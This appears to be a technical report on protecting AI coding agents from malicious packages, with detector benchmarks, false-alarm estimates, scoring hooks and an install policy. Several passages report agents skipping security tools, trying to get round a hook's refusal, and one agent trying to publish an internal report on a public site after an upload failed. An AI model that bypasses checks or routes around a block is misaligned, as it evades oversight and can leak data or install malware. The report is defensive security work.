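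Studies disagree on whether a higher total score goes with better security. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues looked at 2,422 npm and PyPI packages and found that higher totals went with more reported vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability per point. The total explained only 4% of the variation, and the best model using individual checks explained 12%. The most likely explanation for the link is that popular projects both follow more of the recommended practices and attract more people who look for flaws. The sample contained only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study couldn't compare them with packages that had none.

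Zahan and Williams repeated the exercise with 146,951 npm packages, counting only vulnerabilities that were still open and adjusting for each project's age, size and popularity. This time, packages with higher total scores had fewer vulnerabilities and quicker updates. The study is better designed, but the vulnerability result may be partly circular, because Scorecard's total normally includes a score for known vulnerabilities and the team derived many of its vulnerability counts from that same score.

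In one comparison, though, projects with higher totals took about 75 days longer to replace dependencies with known flaws than similar projects with lower totals. Larger and newer projects were an exception. The team suspects that security practices add work that small, old projects struggle to keep up with. Only about 15% of the packages had the data for this comparison.

Both studies counted accidental flaws, and neither tested whether Scorecard predicts account takeovers or malicious releases. Scorecard is reasonable for choosing between two similar libraries that a project will depend on for years, especially if someone reads the individual checks, but an agent can't use it to determine whether a new release is safe to install.

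## How often are automated detectors right?

In tests, the best detectors catch more than 90% of malicious releases and flag only 1% to 2% of harmless ones. Malware is rare on real registries, so even that rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks. It is also unclear how often detectors would catch a hijacked release of a trusted package, because the tests seem to consist mostly of packages that attackers made from scratch.

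### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Published results are hard to compare because developers usually test detectors on their own data. Guo and colleagues ran 11 npm detectors, in 16 variants, on the same 6,420 malicious releases and 7,288 harmless packages. The malicious releases came from five research collections and from public advisories. Three experts reviewed them and removed 1,367 that did nothing recognisably malicious. The harmless set consisted of the latest versions of popular packages.

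The table shows the results for five of the tools, one of them in two variants. Recall is the share of malicious packages that a tool flagged, and precision is the share of flagged packages that were malicious. The last column shows the false-positive rate, calculated from the published results, which is the share of harmless packages that were flagged.

| Detector | How it decides | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
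|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, reading the code | Flags any sensitive function | 98.69% | 50.41% | 85.5% |
| Packj, also running it | Flags sensitive behaviour in a sandbox | 95.47% | 56.82% | 63.9% |
| IntelGuard | Language model compares the code with known attacks | 93.82% | 98.24% | 1.48% |
| GuardDog | Rules, data tracing and a list of harmless scripts | 89.92% | 96.99% | 2.46% |
| GENIE | Data tracing with strict conditions | 46.14% | 99.76% | 0.10% |
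| SocketAI, rebuilt | Language model challenges its own verdict | 44.41% | 98.21% | 0.71% |

Packj's high recall is of little use because the tool flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive JavaScript functions, and most harmless packages use at least one. In the benchmark, 47% of packages were malicious, so flagging every package would have given a precision of 47%, only slightly below Packj's 50%.

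GENIE's rule, by contrast, flags a package only when three pieces of stolen data reach the same web request. It flags almost no harmless packages, but it misses malicious ones that steal fewer pieces or send the data by another route.

GuardDog falls between the two because it requires less evidence than GENIE but more than the presence of a function. Two of its 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious web addresses, account for over 90% of its detections.

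GuardDog may also have had an advantage in this test. The experts judged each release by looking at the code that GuardDog and another tool, OSSGadget, had marked. Datadog's *malicious software packages dataset*, one of the five research collections, supplied 935 of the roughly 9,500 releases that Guo and colleagues started with. GuardDog found most of the packages in that dataset, according to the dataset's description, so malware that GuardDog can't recognise was less likely to be in the test.

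### The same model with very different results

SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. The difference came from how each tool used the model. SocketAI had it challenge its own warnings, while IntelGuard gave it past attacks for comparison. SocketAI's model also tended to give cautious scores, which left real malware below the 0.5 threshold.

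The SocketAI result doesn't show how well Socket's commercial scanner works. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the tool from a research paper because its code was not public, and they warn that Socket's own service may do better.

Another rebuilt SocketAI did much better on Python packages, with a recall of 88% in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-4.1 together with a smaller model and flagged a package if any one of its files looked malicious. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 the code of 809 malicious npm packages without any examples of past attacks, and it caught 94.7% of them at a precision of 98%. These results aren't directly comparable with the larger benchmark, which used different packages and models. Still, they suggest that SocketAI's low recall was due more to its procedure than to language models being unable to recognise malware.

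IntelGuard's result also needs some caution because Wenbo Guo is the lead author of both IntelGuard and the benchmark. Some of the 8,000 reports in IntelGuard's collection may also describe attacks in the benchmark, which would make those attacks easier to recognise than new ones.

### False alarms at scale

A precision of 97% means that 97% of alarms are right, but only where malware is as common as in the benchmark. If one release in 1,000 is malicious, as assumed earlier, 100,000 releases would include 100 malicious and 99,900 harmless ones. GuardDog would catch 100 × 0.899, or about 90, of the malicious ones. It flagged 179 of the 7,288 harmless packages in the test, so it would raise 99,900 × 179 ÷ 7,288, or about 2,450, false alarms.

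| Detector | Malicious releases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, reading the code | 99 | 85,450 | 0.1% |
| IntelGuard | 94 | 1,480 | 6% |
| GuardDog | 90 | 2,450 | 3.5% |
| GENIE | 46 | 96 | 32% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt | 44 | 710 | 6% |

GENIE looks much better here than in the benchmark, because avoiding false alarms matters more when malware is rare. But its estimated number of false alarms is based on only seven in the test, so the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 200.

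The calculation assumes that each detector is as accurate on ordinary releases as it was in the benchmark. Guo and colleagues expect fewer false alarms on ordinary packages than on the popular ones in the benchmark, because popular packages contain more code, and more varied code, that a detector could wrongly flag. They chose popular packages partly to make the test demanding and partly because someone would probably have already found any malware in them.

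*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) tested three scanners on popular and randomly chosen Python packages. PyPI's own checks, applied to the file that runs during installation, flagged 33% of the popular packages and 15% of the random ones. The other two scanners also flagged popular packages more often than random ones.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *CHASE*, Toda and Mori (2026) ran GuardDog on 2,500 harmless packages recently added to PyPI, and it flagged 206 (8.2%). That is more than three times its rate on popular npm packages, although GuardDog uses different rules for Python. *One Detector Fits All* allows a closer comparison because it tested one classifier, with the same threshold, on two groups of Python releases from the same five weeks. The classifier flagged 10% of the harmless releases on PyPI as a whole, but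 only 2.9% of the releases of packages that a large company used.

The estimates of 2,450 and 1,480 could therefore be too low or too high for a whole registry. Popular packages are still the right comparison for an agent that mostly installs well-known libraries. Even for such an agent, false alarms add up quickly, because one install can bring in many packages. If GuardDog flags 2.46% of harmless packages independently of one another, an install of 100 harmless packages has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. IntelGuard's lower rate would still give a 78% chance.

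### What registry administrators can tolerate

*Bad Snakes* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) also covers what PyPI's administrators wanted from a scanner. The team interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and one academic in the summer of 2022. An administrator could spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports and needed about a minute for each. PyPI received around 20,000 releases a week, and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages a week, so real malware already took up the whole 20 minutes.

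This is why the administrators could accept a false-positive rate of at most 0.001% for a scan after publication, and an even lower rate for one that blocks uploads. At 20,000 releases a week, a rate of 0.001% would produce one false alarm every five weeks. IntelGuard's rate in the npm benchmark would produce nearly 300 a week.

The administrators didn't mind if a scanner missed a lot of malicious packages. Many such packages had almost no real downloads, and the administrators expected a skilled attacker to get past any automated check. They mainly wanted help with the steady stream of crude attacks.

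None of the scanners of the time was nearly accurate enough. PyPI introduced its own malware checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later. When Vu and colleagues ran three scanners on all the Python files in a package, each one flagged a larger share of popular packages than of malicious ones. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package reduced false alarms, but the scanners then missed most of the malware.

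Three interviews is a small sample, though fewer than ten people did this work at PyPI. PyPI has since hired a full-time safety engineer, so the 20-minute limit is out of date. PyPI still relies on outside researchers, as it did in 2022. Security companies can tolerate a much higher false-positive rate than a registry can, because they sort through the alarms themselves and gain publicity from what they find.

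### Detectors on live registry traffic

Newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms than the 2022 scanners, even on real uploads. *MalGuard* (2025) presents a detector for Python packages that its developers ran on every package they could collect from PyPI over about five weeks. PyGuard, the detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, scanned new PyPI packages for three months.

| Detector | What it scanned | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Recall |
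|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyGuard | 8,249 new packages, March to June 2024 | 233 | At least 219 | Unknown |
| MalGuard | 64,348 packages, December 2024 to January 2025 | 144 | 113 | Unknown |
| *One Detector Fits All*, strict threshold | 91,949 releases, March to May 2025 | 173 | 92 | 43% |
| *One Detector Fits All*, looser threshold | The same releases | 961 | 180 | 83% |

MalGuard's 31 false alarms were about 0.05% of the harmless packages. Twenty-five of the 31 were test uploads that used the network or ran commands without doing any damage. The other six were pranks, including one that displayed "Crazy Thursday" messages on the user's screen. Holding such packages back for review would inconvenience few people.

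No public database had listed PyGuard's 219 finds as malicious, and PyPI removed all of them. The other 14 flagged packages may have been false alarms or malware that someone had already reported. Neither PyGuard's nor MalGuard's developers checked all the packages their detector passed, so nobody knows how much malware the detectors missed.

*One Detector Fits All* has the most informative live results because it also counts the malware its detector missed. The developers compared the detector's alarms with two public databases of malicious packages and found 216 malicious releases in all, or about one in 426. At the looser of two thresholds, the detector caught 83% of them but raised 781 false alarms. The stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 81 but missed more than half of the malware. Both detection rates are probably too high, because undiscovered malware is counted as harmless.

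At the strict threshold, PyPI's administrators would spend about 32 minutes a week checking alarms, 15 on false ones and 17 on correct ones. The developers argue that this threshold would suit the administrators, but they count only the time spent on false alarms, of which there were 81 in 37 days. The false-positive rate was also almost 90 times the limit that the administrators had given.

Malware is harder to detect in live traffic than in a benchmark. An earlier version of the same detector caught 95% of the malware in a research collection but only 69% on PyPI in late 2024, with both thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. Adding the 2024 uploads to the training data raised recall on the 2025 traffic from 71% to 83%. Developers of a detector therefore need a supply of recent, ordinary packages as well as a collection of old malware.

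Toda and Mori's detector, CHASE, has the best published figures, though they don't come from live traffic. It uses a team of language models to plan an investigation, decode hidden code and look up suspicious web addresses. CHASE caught 492 of 500 malicious Python packages on the first attempt and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished checking. If one release in 1,000 were malicious, CHASE would catch about 98 malicious releases and raise about 80 false alarms per 100,000 releases. Because the false alarm estimate is based on only two errors, the true number could plausibly be from 10 to 290.

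The recall is harder to trust, because the malicious packages came from a public collection and CHASE can search the web. In the example Toda and Mori describe, CHASE found that seven security companies had already flagged the attacker's web address. That information usually doesn't exist yet on the day of a new attack. CHASE also takes a median of 4.5 minutes per package, and the first known axios infection came 89 seconds after publication, so CHASE could protect an agent only if installation were delayed until the result was ready.

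### How detectors age

A detector can get worse without any change to its code, because the malware changes. Guo and colleagues grouped the malicious releases in their dataset by year and measured how many each tool caught. The decision-tree variant of SAP, a classifier that mostly uses statistics about a package's files, caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. Cerebro, which uses a small language model trained on the behaviour of earlier malware, caught 77% of the malware from 2022 but only 27% from 2024 and 2025.

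Between 2022 and 2023, attackers hid their code less, and malware became shorter and simpler. SAP's developers had trained it on just 102 malicious packages, and it had learned to associate malware with features such as scrambled text. When attackers switched to a few plain commands, SAP misclassified their packages as ordinary ones. ProfMal, a newer tool that analyzes how a program behaves, declined less but still fell from 90% to 66% between 2021 and 2023.

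IntelGuard stayed above 91% for every period from 2021 onwards. Guo and colleagues think this is because the tool compares the purpose of the code with that of earlier attacks, and thieves still want the same things. Another reason could be that its reports overlap with the benchmark.

GuardDog also did well on recent malware, at 91%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to updates to its rules. However, they tested one version of GuardDog on malware from every year, and its maintainers may have written some of the rules after seeing the attacks. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by contrast, reports that GuardDog caught 94% of the PyPI malware in the main test set but only 68% in a set of newer packages.

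GuardDog may soon become less effective again, because one of its two most productive rules will find less malware if npm 12 leads attackers to move their code out of install scripts. No published benchmark yet contains enough malware from after the change to measure the effect.

Attackers can also speed up the process by rewriting their code to evade a particular detector. *One Detector Fits All* tested this by rewriting malware automatically, for example by encoding web addresses or calling functions in unusual ways. Recall fell from 95% to 24%. Adding rewritten malware to the training data brought it back to 87% against the same techniques. Most real attackers don't seem to do this, since only 26% of the malicious packages that the detectors found on PyPI in late 2024 used any of these techniques.

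### Combining detectors

Combining two detectors can help if they miss different malicious packages. Guo and colleagues tested every pair in two ways, flagging a package if either tool flagged it or only if both did. The highest F1 score came from the either-tool rule with IntelGuard and MalPacDetector, a classifier that checks 24 security-related features.

Adding a second tool can also produce more false alarms than correct detections. GuardDog missed 647 malicious releases, so a second tool could add at most 647 correct detections. Packj would have caught most of them but would also have added about 6,000 false alarms. Combining two versions of SAP with different classifiers brought almost no improvement, because they used the same features and made the same mistakes.

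The F1 score is a poor guide to which pair to use on a real registry, because it comes from a benchmark in which nearly half the packages are malicious. The same calculation for 100,000 releases gives a different picture:

| Setup | F1 in the benchmark | Malicious releases caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard or MalPacDetector | 97.02% | 97 | 2,820 |
| IntelGuard alone | 95.98% | 94 | 1,480 |
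| GuardDog and IntelGuard must agree | 92.44% | 86 | 400 |

The pair with the best F1 catches three more malicious releases than IntelGuard alone but raises about 1,340 more false alarms. If GuardDog and IntelGuard must both flag a release, they catch eight fewer than IntelGuard alone but eliminate nearly three quarters of its false alarms. Despite its low F1, this last setup is probably the best of the three for a check that blocks installs automatically.

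Running GuardDog first is also the fastest way to use a language model, because the model then only has to check the roughly 2,540 releases out of 100,000 that GuardDog flags. In the npm benchmark, GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, compared with 146 for SocketAI, which uses a language model.

Sending the model less code reduces the cost further. PyGuard uses fixed patterns for the clear cases and shows the model only the relevant parts of the rest. It cost 2.3 cents per package, compared with 15.6 cents for the rebuilt SocketAI. For npm's 30,000 packages a day, the daily cost would be about $690 instead of $4,680. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*, cut the cost of scanning 2,168 code repositories from $86.25 to $5.19 by extracting only the code connected to sensitive functions. They then scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338 and found 564 malicious ones that nobody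 had reported. A large registry or company can easily afford this, so price is no longer a good reason to avoid using language models.

### Would they catch a stolen package?

All these results give every malicious release equal weight, although some do far more harm than others. OpenSourceMalware's *The software supply chain malware landscape* (2026) contrasts packages that are "born bad" with account takeovers, which usually target packages with many downloads. With the mix Databricks found, a detector could have a recall of 93% while missing every hijacked package, and therefore almost all the exposure.

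A benchmark could rule this out by reporting hijacked releases separately, but the large ones don't:

| Test | Malicious examples | Hijacked releases of trusted packages |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' npm benchmark | 6,420 | Not reported |
| CHASE | 500 | Not reported |
| *One Detector Fits All*, PyPI traffic in 2025 | 216 | Not reported |
| *One Detector Fits All*, company's dependencies | 0 | 0 |
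| PyGuard's live scan | At least 219 | None, because all the packages were new |

*One Detector Fits All* reports a 37-day test at a company that used 584 Python packages, the kind of software an agent would install. Nobody attacked any of the packages during that time, so the test measured false alarms but not recall.

Throwaway packages also make a test easier because attackers upload the same code under many names. PyGuard's developers studied 8,543 malicious packages and found only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code. They tested PyGuard on a random fifth of their whole collection, so some of the test malware probably duplicated malware it had already learned from. It caught 99% of the test malware but 94% of the malware in newer packages. An attacker who hijacks a package, however, usually has just one chance and may write new code for it.

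Hijacked releases may be harder to catch because the harmful part can be a few lines in a large, legitimate program or, as with axios, in a dependency. Of the 19 malicious packages PyGuard missed in its main test, eight were harmful only because of a dependency.

A hijacked package has earlier releases to compare the new one with. Early attempts to use this comparison produced too many alarms. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) describes a method that looked for unusual updates and flagged 539 of 2,288, nearly a quarter. Its developers didn't investigate the flagged updates in detail, so it is unknown whether any were malicious.

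*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) is one of the few studies to test a check specifically on hijackings. It examines pnpm's `no-downgrade` rule, which refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier release's. The researchers ran the rule on 12 reconstructed attacks that used stolen credentials and on npm's malware advisories. They also ran it on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, and it blocked the latest version of 16.

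The rule can work only if a package's earlier releases carried such evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of them by adding the evidence. Some false alarms occur because maintainers publish a fix for an older series by hand. Comparing each release only with others in its own series would avoid those false alarms, but it would also miss axios 0.30.4, the attacker's release for users of the older series.

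Twelve attacks are too few to measure recall well. Even if a detector caught all 12, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would extend down to 74%. A better test would use every known hijacked release, along with the normal releases before it, and run each detector as it was on the day before the attack. Socket's scanner and Desimone's tool flagged parts of the axios attack within hours, without hindsight. But these are single successes, and neither company has published how many hijackings its scanner missed or how many harmless updates it flagged.

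## Should the agent consult the score or be bound by it?

A hook or gateway should enforce the score whenever an agent installs a package, because agents sometimes skip an optional check or ignore its result. Checking the score is still useful earlier, when the agent is choosing between packages and none of their code has run.

### An agent that can ask

Scoring services often connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving a language model access to outside tools. A check then works like this:

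1. The developer connects the service, and the agent's software adds a description of the tool to the model's context, the text that the model works from.
2. When the model considers a package, it may call the tool with the package's name and version.
3. The service returns a score or verdict, which also goes into the context.
4. The model decides whether to run the install command.

Nothing forces the model to call the tool in step 2 or to follow the verdict in step 4.

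*State of Dependency Management 2025*, an Endor Labs report by Plate and Compagna (2025), is the best-known evidence for this design. They tested the package versions that coding agents recommended for PyPI, npm, Maven (Java) and NuGet (.NET). The tests used three models in Cursor, an AI code editor, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. About 20% of the recommended versions were safe when the agents had no security tools, compared with 57% when they had them, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*.

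A version counted as safe if it existed and had no known vulnerability. By that definition axios 1.14.1 was safe on the night of the attack, because no advisory listed it yet. The result therefore shows that agents choose better versions when they can look them up, but it is little evidence of whether they would avoid malware. Even with the tools, 43% of the recommended versions were vulnerable or didn't exist.

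The report also found that 34% of recommended versions didn't exist, far more than the 3.6% to 5.0% of package names in Churilov's test. The difference is probably partly because the report also counts invented version numbers of real packages. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in the result because it launched a product in March 2026 to find vulnerabilities from inside coding assistants, according to Sacra's *Endor Labs vs Snyk*.

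### What went wrong at SafeDep

SafeDep, another company that sells package security, at first gave agents direct access to its scanner. *Why We Built a Hosted MCP Server to Stop Malicious Packages* describes the problems SafeDep's staff had when they used the scanner this way with Claude Code.

The scanner returned everything it had on a package, including vulnerability reports, dependency trees and licence details. After a few checks, this data filled so much of the context that the agent lost track of the user's task. The scanner's functions also appeared as separate tools, and the agent often used the wrong ones. When a user asked it to check the npm package nx, it might look up the wrong version, or check for vulnerabilities but not malware. Sometimes it ran `npm install` without using the tools at all.

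SafeDep replaced all this with a single tool that returns a short verdict and just enough evidence to support it. This change makes sense for any package score, because an agent needs to know whether to install, stop or ask, and a page of raw findings makes that harder to work out. But SafeDep gives no figures for how much the new design helped, and an agent can still skip the tool.

The tool also covers only the packages that the agent requests, not their transitive dependencies, where the axios attacker put the malware. For more protection, SafeDep recommends another of its products, which combines a proxy with a sandbox.

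### Do agents follow the verdict?

Agents usually follow a clear score. In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino told ten models that a teammate had recommended a package and asked for the install command. All 30 package names were invented. Without a tool to look up the names, the models gave the command for 0% to 87% of them, depending on the model. With the tool, the range was 0% to 3%.

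Only two of the 299 answers with the tool were wrong. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the command to install an invented Julia package, although the tool's result was a warning not to install it. According to Rubino, the model relied on its own guess because the name fitted Julia's naming conventions so well.

Rubino works on DepScope, the service that supplied the tool. The test was also easy. Each conversation was a single question, so there was no long task to distract the model. The three local models couldn't use the tool, so Rubino pasted the tool's result into their prompts. A package that doesn't exist can't be installed anyway. Telling an agent that today's release of a famous library is dangerous would be a harder test.

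*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, which has no vendor's tool to promote, tested nine combinations of a model and an agent program on projects whose setup files contained a trap. The agents had no score to consult. They caught most misspelled package names but usually accepted packages from an untrusted source. When a project specified a package version with a known vulnerability, the agents installed it in all 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 often named the vulnerability, but only after installing the package.

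The agent program mattered as much as the model. Opus 4.8 caught one of the untrusted sources in all ten Claude Code runs, but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. On a different attack, Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code.

Security instructions helped only with the danger they mentioned. Telling OpenAI's models to check where packages came from raised detection of a hidden source from 0% to 93%, but detection of vulnerable versions stayed at 0%. When given an instruction about versions, Sonnet 4.6 refused a vulnerable version in all ten runs, up from two. A developer who relies on instructions therefore has to anticipate every danger.

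One part of the study comes close to an independent test of whether agents use an automated verdict. npm prints a warning after it installs a version with a known vulnerability. In 20 such installs, Opus 4.8 passed the warning on to the user every time, and GPT-5.5 did so once.

### A hook that decides

Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex all support hooks. In Claude Code, a hook that enforces a score works like this:

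1. The model proposes a command such as `npm install axios`.
2. Before running it, Claude Code passes the command to the hook.
3. The hook recognises an install, extracts the package names and versions, and requests their scores from a service.
4. The hook returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" shows the user a permission prompt. "Deny" cancels the command, and the model receives the hook's reason.
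5. If the model tries another command, the hook checks that one too.

The whole exchange can be quick. Commit gives a half-second limit for its Cursor hook. A refusal holds even when the user has turned off permission prompts, according to *Claude Code Hooks Explained*.

The command names only the packages the agent wants, so a hook that scores only those has the same gap as SafeDep's tool. To close the gap, the hook can have npm write the lockfile without installing anything, then score every release listed in it.

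A hook checks for certain commands or changes to certain files, so it misses installs that begin any other way. A gateway doesn't depend on the wording of the command, because it handles the download itself. An organisation should therefore use the gateway to enforce the rule, and the hook to stop the agent early and explain why.

Whether a hook binds the agent depends on two settings. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, if a hook crashes, Claude Code in most cases runs the command anyway, unless the hook is configured to block it. If the scoring service goes down, a carelessly written hook may therefore let every package through. A project's own settings file can also switch off a user's hooks, which matters when an agent is working on a stranger's project. Hooks that an administrator installs centrally stay on.

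### Two tests of blocking hooks

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* also presents a hook of about 400 lines that checks Python install commands for suspicious names, sources and versions. The hook caught 10 of the 11 attacks that its developers tried, including the vulnerable versions that no agent had refused. It missed an attack in which an error message recommended a real but unrelated package. Every agent had refused that one without the hook, because the project's own files never mentioned the package. The developers built the hook for these same attacks, so the result probably overstates how well it would do against others, but it does show that a fixed check and a model's judgement can each catch attacks that the other misses.

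*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tests a hook that compares each dependency an agent writes into a manifest with the newest release on the registry. If the version is outdated or the package doesn't exist, the hook blocks the change and suggests a correction. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the open-source agent program OpenCode both attempted each of 60 programming tasks three times with the hook and three times without it.

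| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an outdated version, without the hook | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| Runs with an outdated first attempt, with the hook | 42 of 144 | 54 of 148 |
| Of those, corrected after the hook's message | 39 (93%) | 52 (96%) |

The agents kept making the same mistakes, but the hook corrected nearly all of them. In two of the five failures, the hook couldn't read an unusual section of a manifest, and in another the agent kept an older version for compatibility.

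The remaining two failures happened because DeepSeek treated the hook's message as a possible prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to give a model instructions. This was reasonable, since the message recommended releases newer than anything in the model's training data, and OpenCode presented it as an ordinary error without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat them like the user's own words, and Opus never flagged them as suspicious. A refusal should therefore identify its source, or a careful model may try to get around it.

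YUL always requires the newest release, which can conflict with another security rule, the cooldown. On the night of 31 March, it would have directed an agent that chose axios 1.14.0 to use the poisoned 1.14.1 instead. A hook like this should recommend the newest release that has passed the cooldown.

### What blocking costs

The most obvious drawback of binding the agent to the score is false alarms. When GuardDog and IntelGuard both had to agree, they flagged about 0.4% of harmless packages. Bloom Security estimated that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's computer, excluding dependencies. At that rate the developer would see one or two wrong refusals a month, which most people could tolerate. An install of 100 packages, counting dependencies, would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The hook can avoid many of these false alarms by scoring only releases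 that aren't already in the lockfile.

Sending every doubtful case to a person isn't a good answer, because people soon approve by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

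An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making that classifier the default, so it had a reason to publish the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. But a harmful install is probably even harder for a person to catch than these commands were, because `npm install axios` looks the same whether or not the package has been compromised.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval. People do seem to pay attention when a question is rare and substantive. A hold should therefore be rare and show the reason for the doubt as well as the command.

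An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying a worse alternative. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. Similarly, an agent refused a well-known library might replace it with an obscure one. The hook will score the replacement too, but the score doesn't measure whether it does the job properly.

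The agent may also write the function itself instead of installing a package. This is often fine for ten lines that format a date, and it removes the risk of a malicious release. It is a bad idea for encryption or for reading complicated file formats, because mistakes are easy to make and no public advisory will cover the agent's version.

Sharma and colleagues found little sign that the hook makes agents do without the package. Opus completed 34 of its 180 runs without declaring the expected dependency when there was no hook, and 36 when there was one. For DeepSeek, the number fell from 40 to 31 with the hook. However, YUL nearly always offers a version that the agent can use instead. A hook that only refuses gives the agent more reason to do without the package.

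### When the score is wrong

A good score will still miss some malware, so an organisation also has to limit what a bad package can do. There is a strong argument for treating the resolver, the part of a package manager that chooses releases, as a security boundary, because each time an agent runs it, someone outside the organisation may get to run code inside. The organisation should decide in advance what the resolver may fetch, record what it does fetch, and refuse the install if the check itself cannot be completed.

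Four measures limit the damage:

- **A sandbox.** The agent installs packages in an isolated environment that can reach the registry and nothing else. This would have kept the axios install script from downloading its trojan. The program should run in a sandbox too, since some malware waits until then.
- **No stored credentials.** The agent should get temporary keys that cover only the current task, not the developer's own. An agent that never publishes packages has no use for an npm token, and malware can't steal a token that isn't there.
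- **An approved list.** The agent can install packages on the list freely and needs permission for others. An entry should cover the package's name only, so that each new release still goes through the checks.
- **A log of installs.** It should record the exact release, the time and the task, and it should be stored on another machine in case malware deletes its traces, as it did with axios. Failed requests are worth logging as well, because they reveal which names the model invents.

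Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs to reach. Some agents, such as Codex, come with a sandbox. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Knowledge Base* says that by default it lets commands write only inside the project's folder and gives them no network access. An administrator then has to allow the registry's address before the agent can install anything.

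These measures also reduce the harm from false alarms, because an organisation can set a higher threshold for blocking. If a malicious package cannot reach credentials or outside servers, the organisation can accept the risk of letting a mildly suspicious one through.

### Three packages and three outcomes

A workable policy needs three outcomes, because many releases are neither clearly safe nor clearly malicious. One reasonable version, applied to every release that an install would fetch, is:

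- **Refuse** if a malware list includes the release, if two scanners agree that it is malicious, or if the agent requests a package less than three months old that the user didn't mention.
- **Hold** if the release is less than seven days old, if it has a new install script, if it has lost its provenance attestation, if it brings in a dependency less than three months old, or if the scan failed.
- **Allow** everything else.

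If the releases in one install get different outcomes, the strictest outcome applies to the whole install. The time limits are judgements, and another organisation might choose different ones.

| | Established release | New release of a popular package | Unknown name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A date library's release from eight months ago | axios 1.14.1 at 02:21 UTC on 31 March | A helper for pandas, registered nine days ago |
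| Findings | No warnings, no new dependencies | Two hours old, no attestation, a new dependency with an install script | No history, and only the model suggested it |
| Outcome | Allow | Hold | Refuse |
| What the agent does | Installs it in the sandbox | Uses an older release for now | Looks for an established package |

The date library installs without a prompt, as most packages should. The sandbox still matters, because a long-lived malicious release such as function-flag's could pass all these rules if it were not on the malware list.

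Age alone is enough to hold axios 1.14.1. The agent receives the version number of the newest release that has passed the cooldown, installs that release and carries on, so nobody has to make a decision overnight. An organisation that received Socket's early warning could have refused the install outright.

A person needs to decide only if the project can't wait, for example because the new release fixes a serious flaw. The approval request should show that axios has dropped its attestation and added a dependency first published 20 hours ago, so that the person has a real chance of saying no. Any approval should cover only that exact release and its exact dependencies.

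The third package supposedly helps make pivot tables with pandas, a Python library for data analysis. It may be an honest beginner's project or a trap for agents. Neither the agent nor a person who has never heard of the package can tell which, so asking the person would achieve little. The agent would lose little by refusing to install it, because pandas can already make pivot tables.

It would be different if the user had asked for the package by name, perhaps because a colleague published it last week. The user would then know something that the registry's data doesn't show, so the policy should have the agent hold the install and ask the user.

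The refusal should include the reason and an instruction to look for an established package. Otherwise the agent may produce another plausible name. If that happens several times in a row, the agent should stop and ask the user what the package was supposed to do. Claude Code's classifier similarly hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row.
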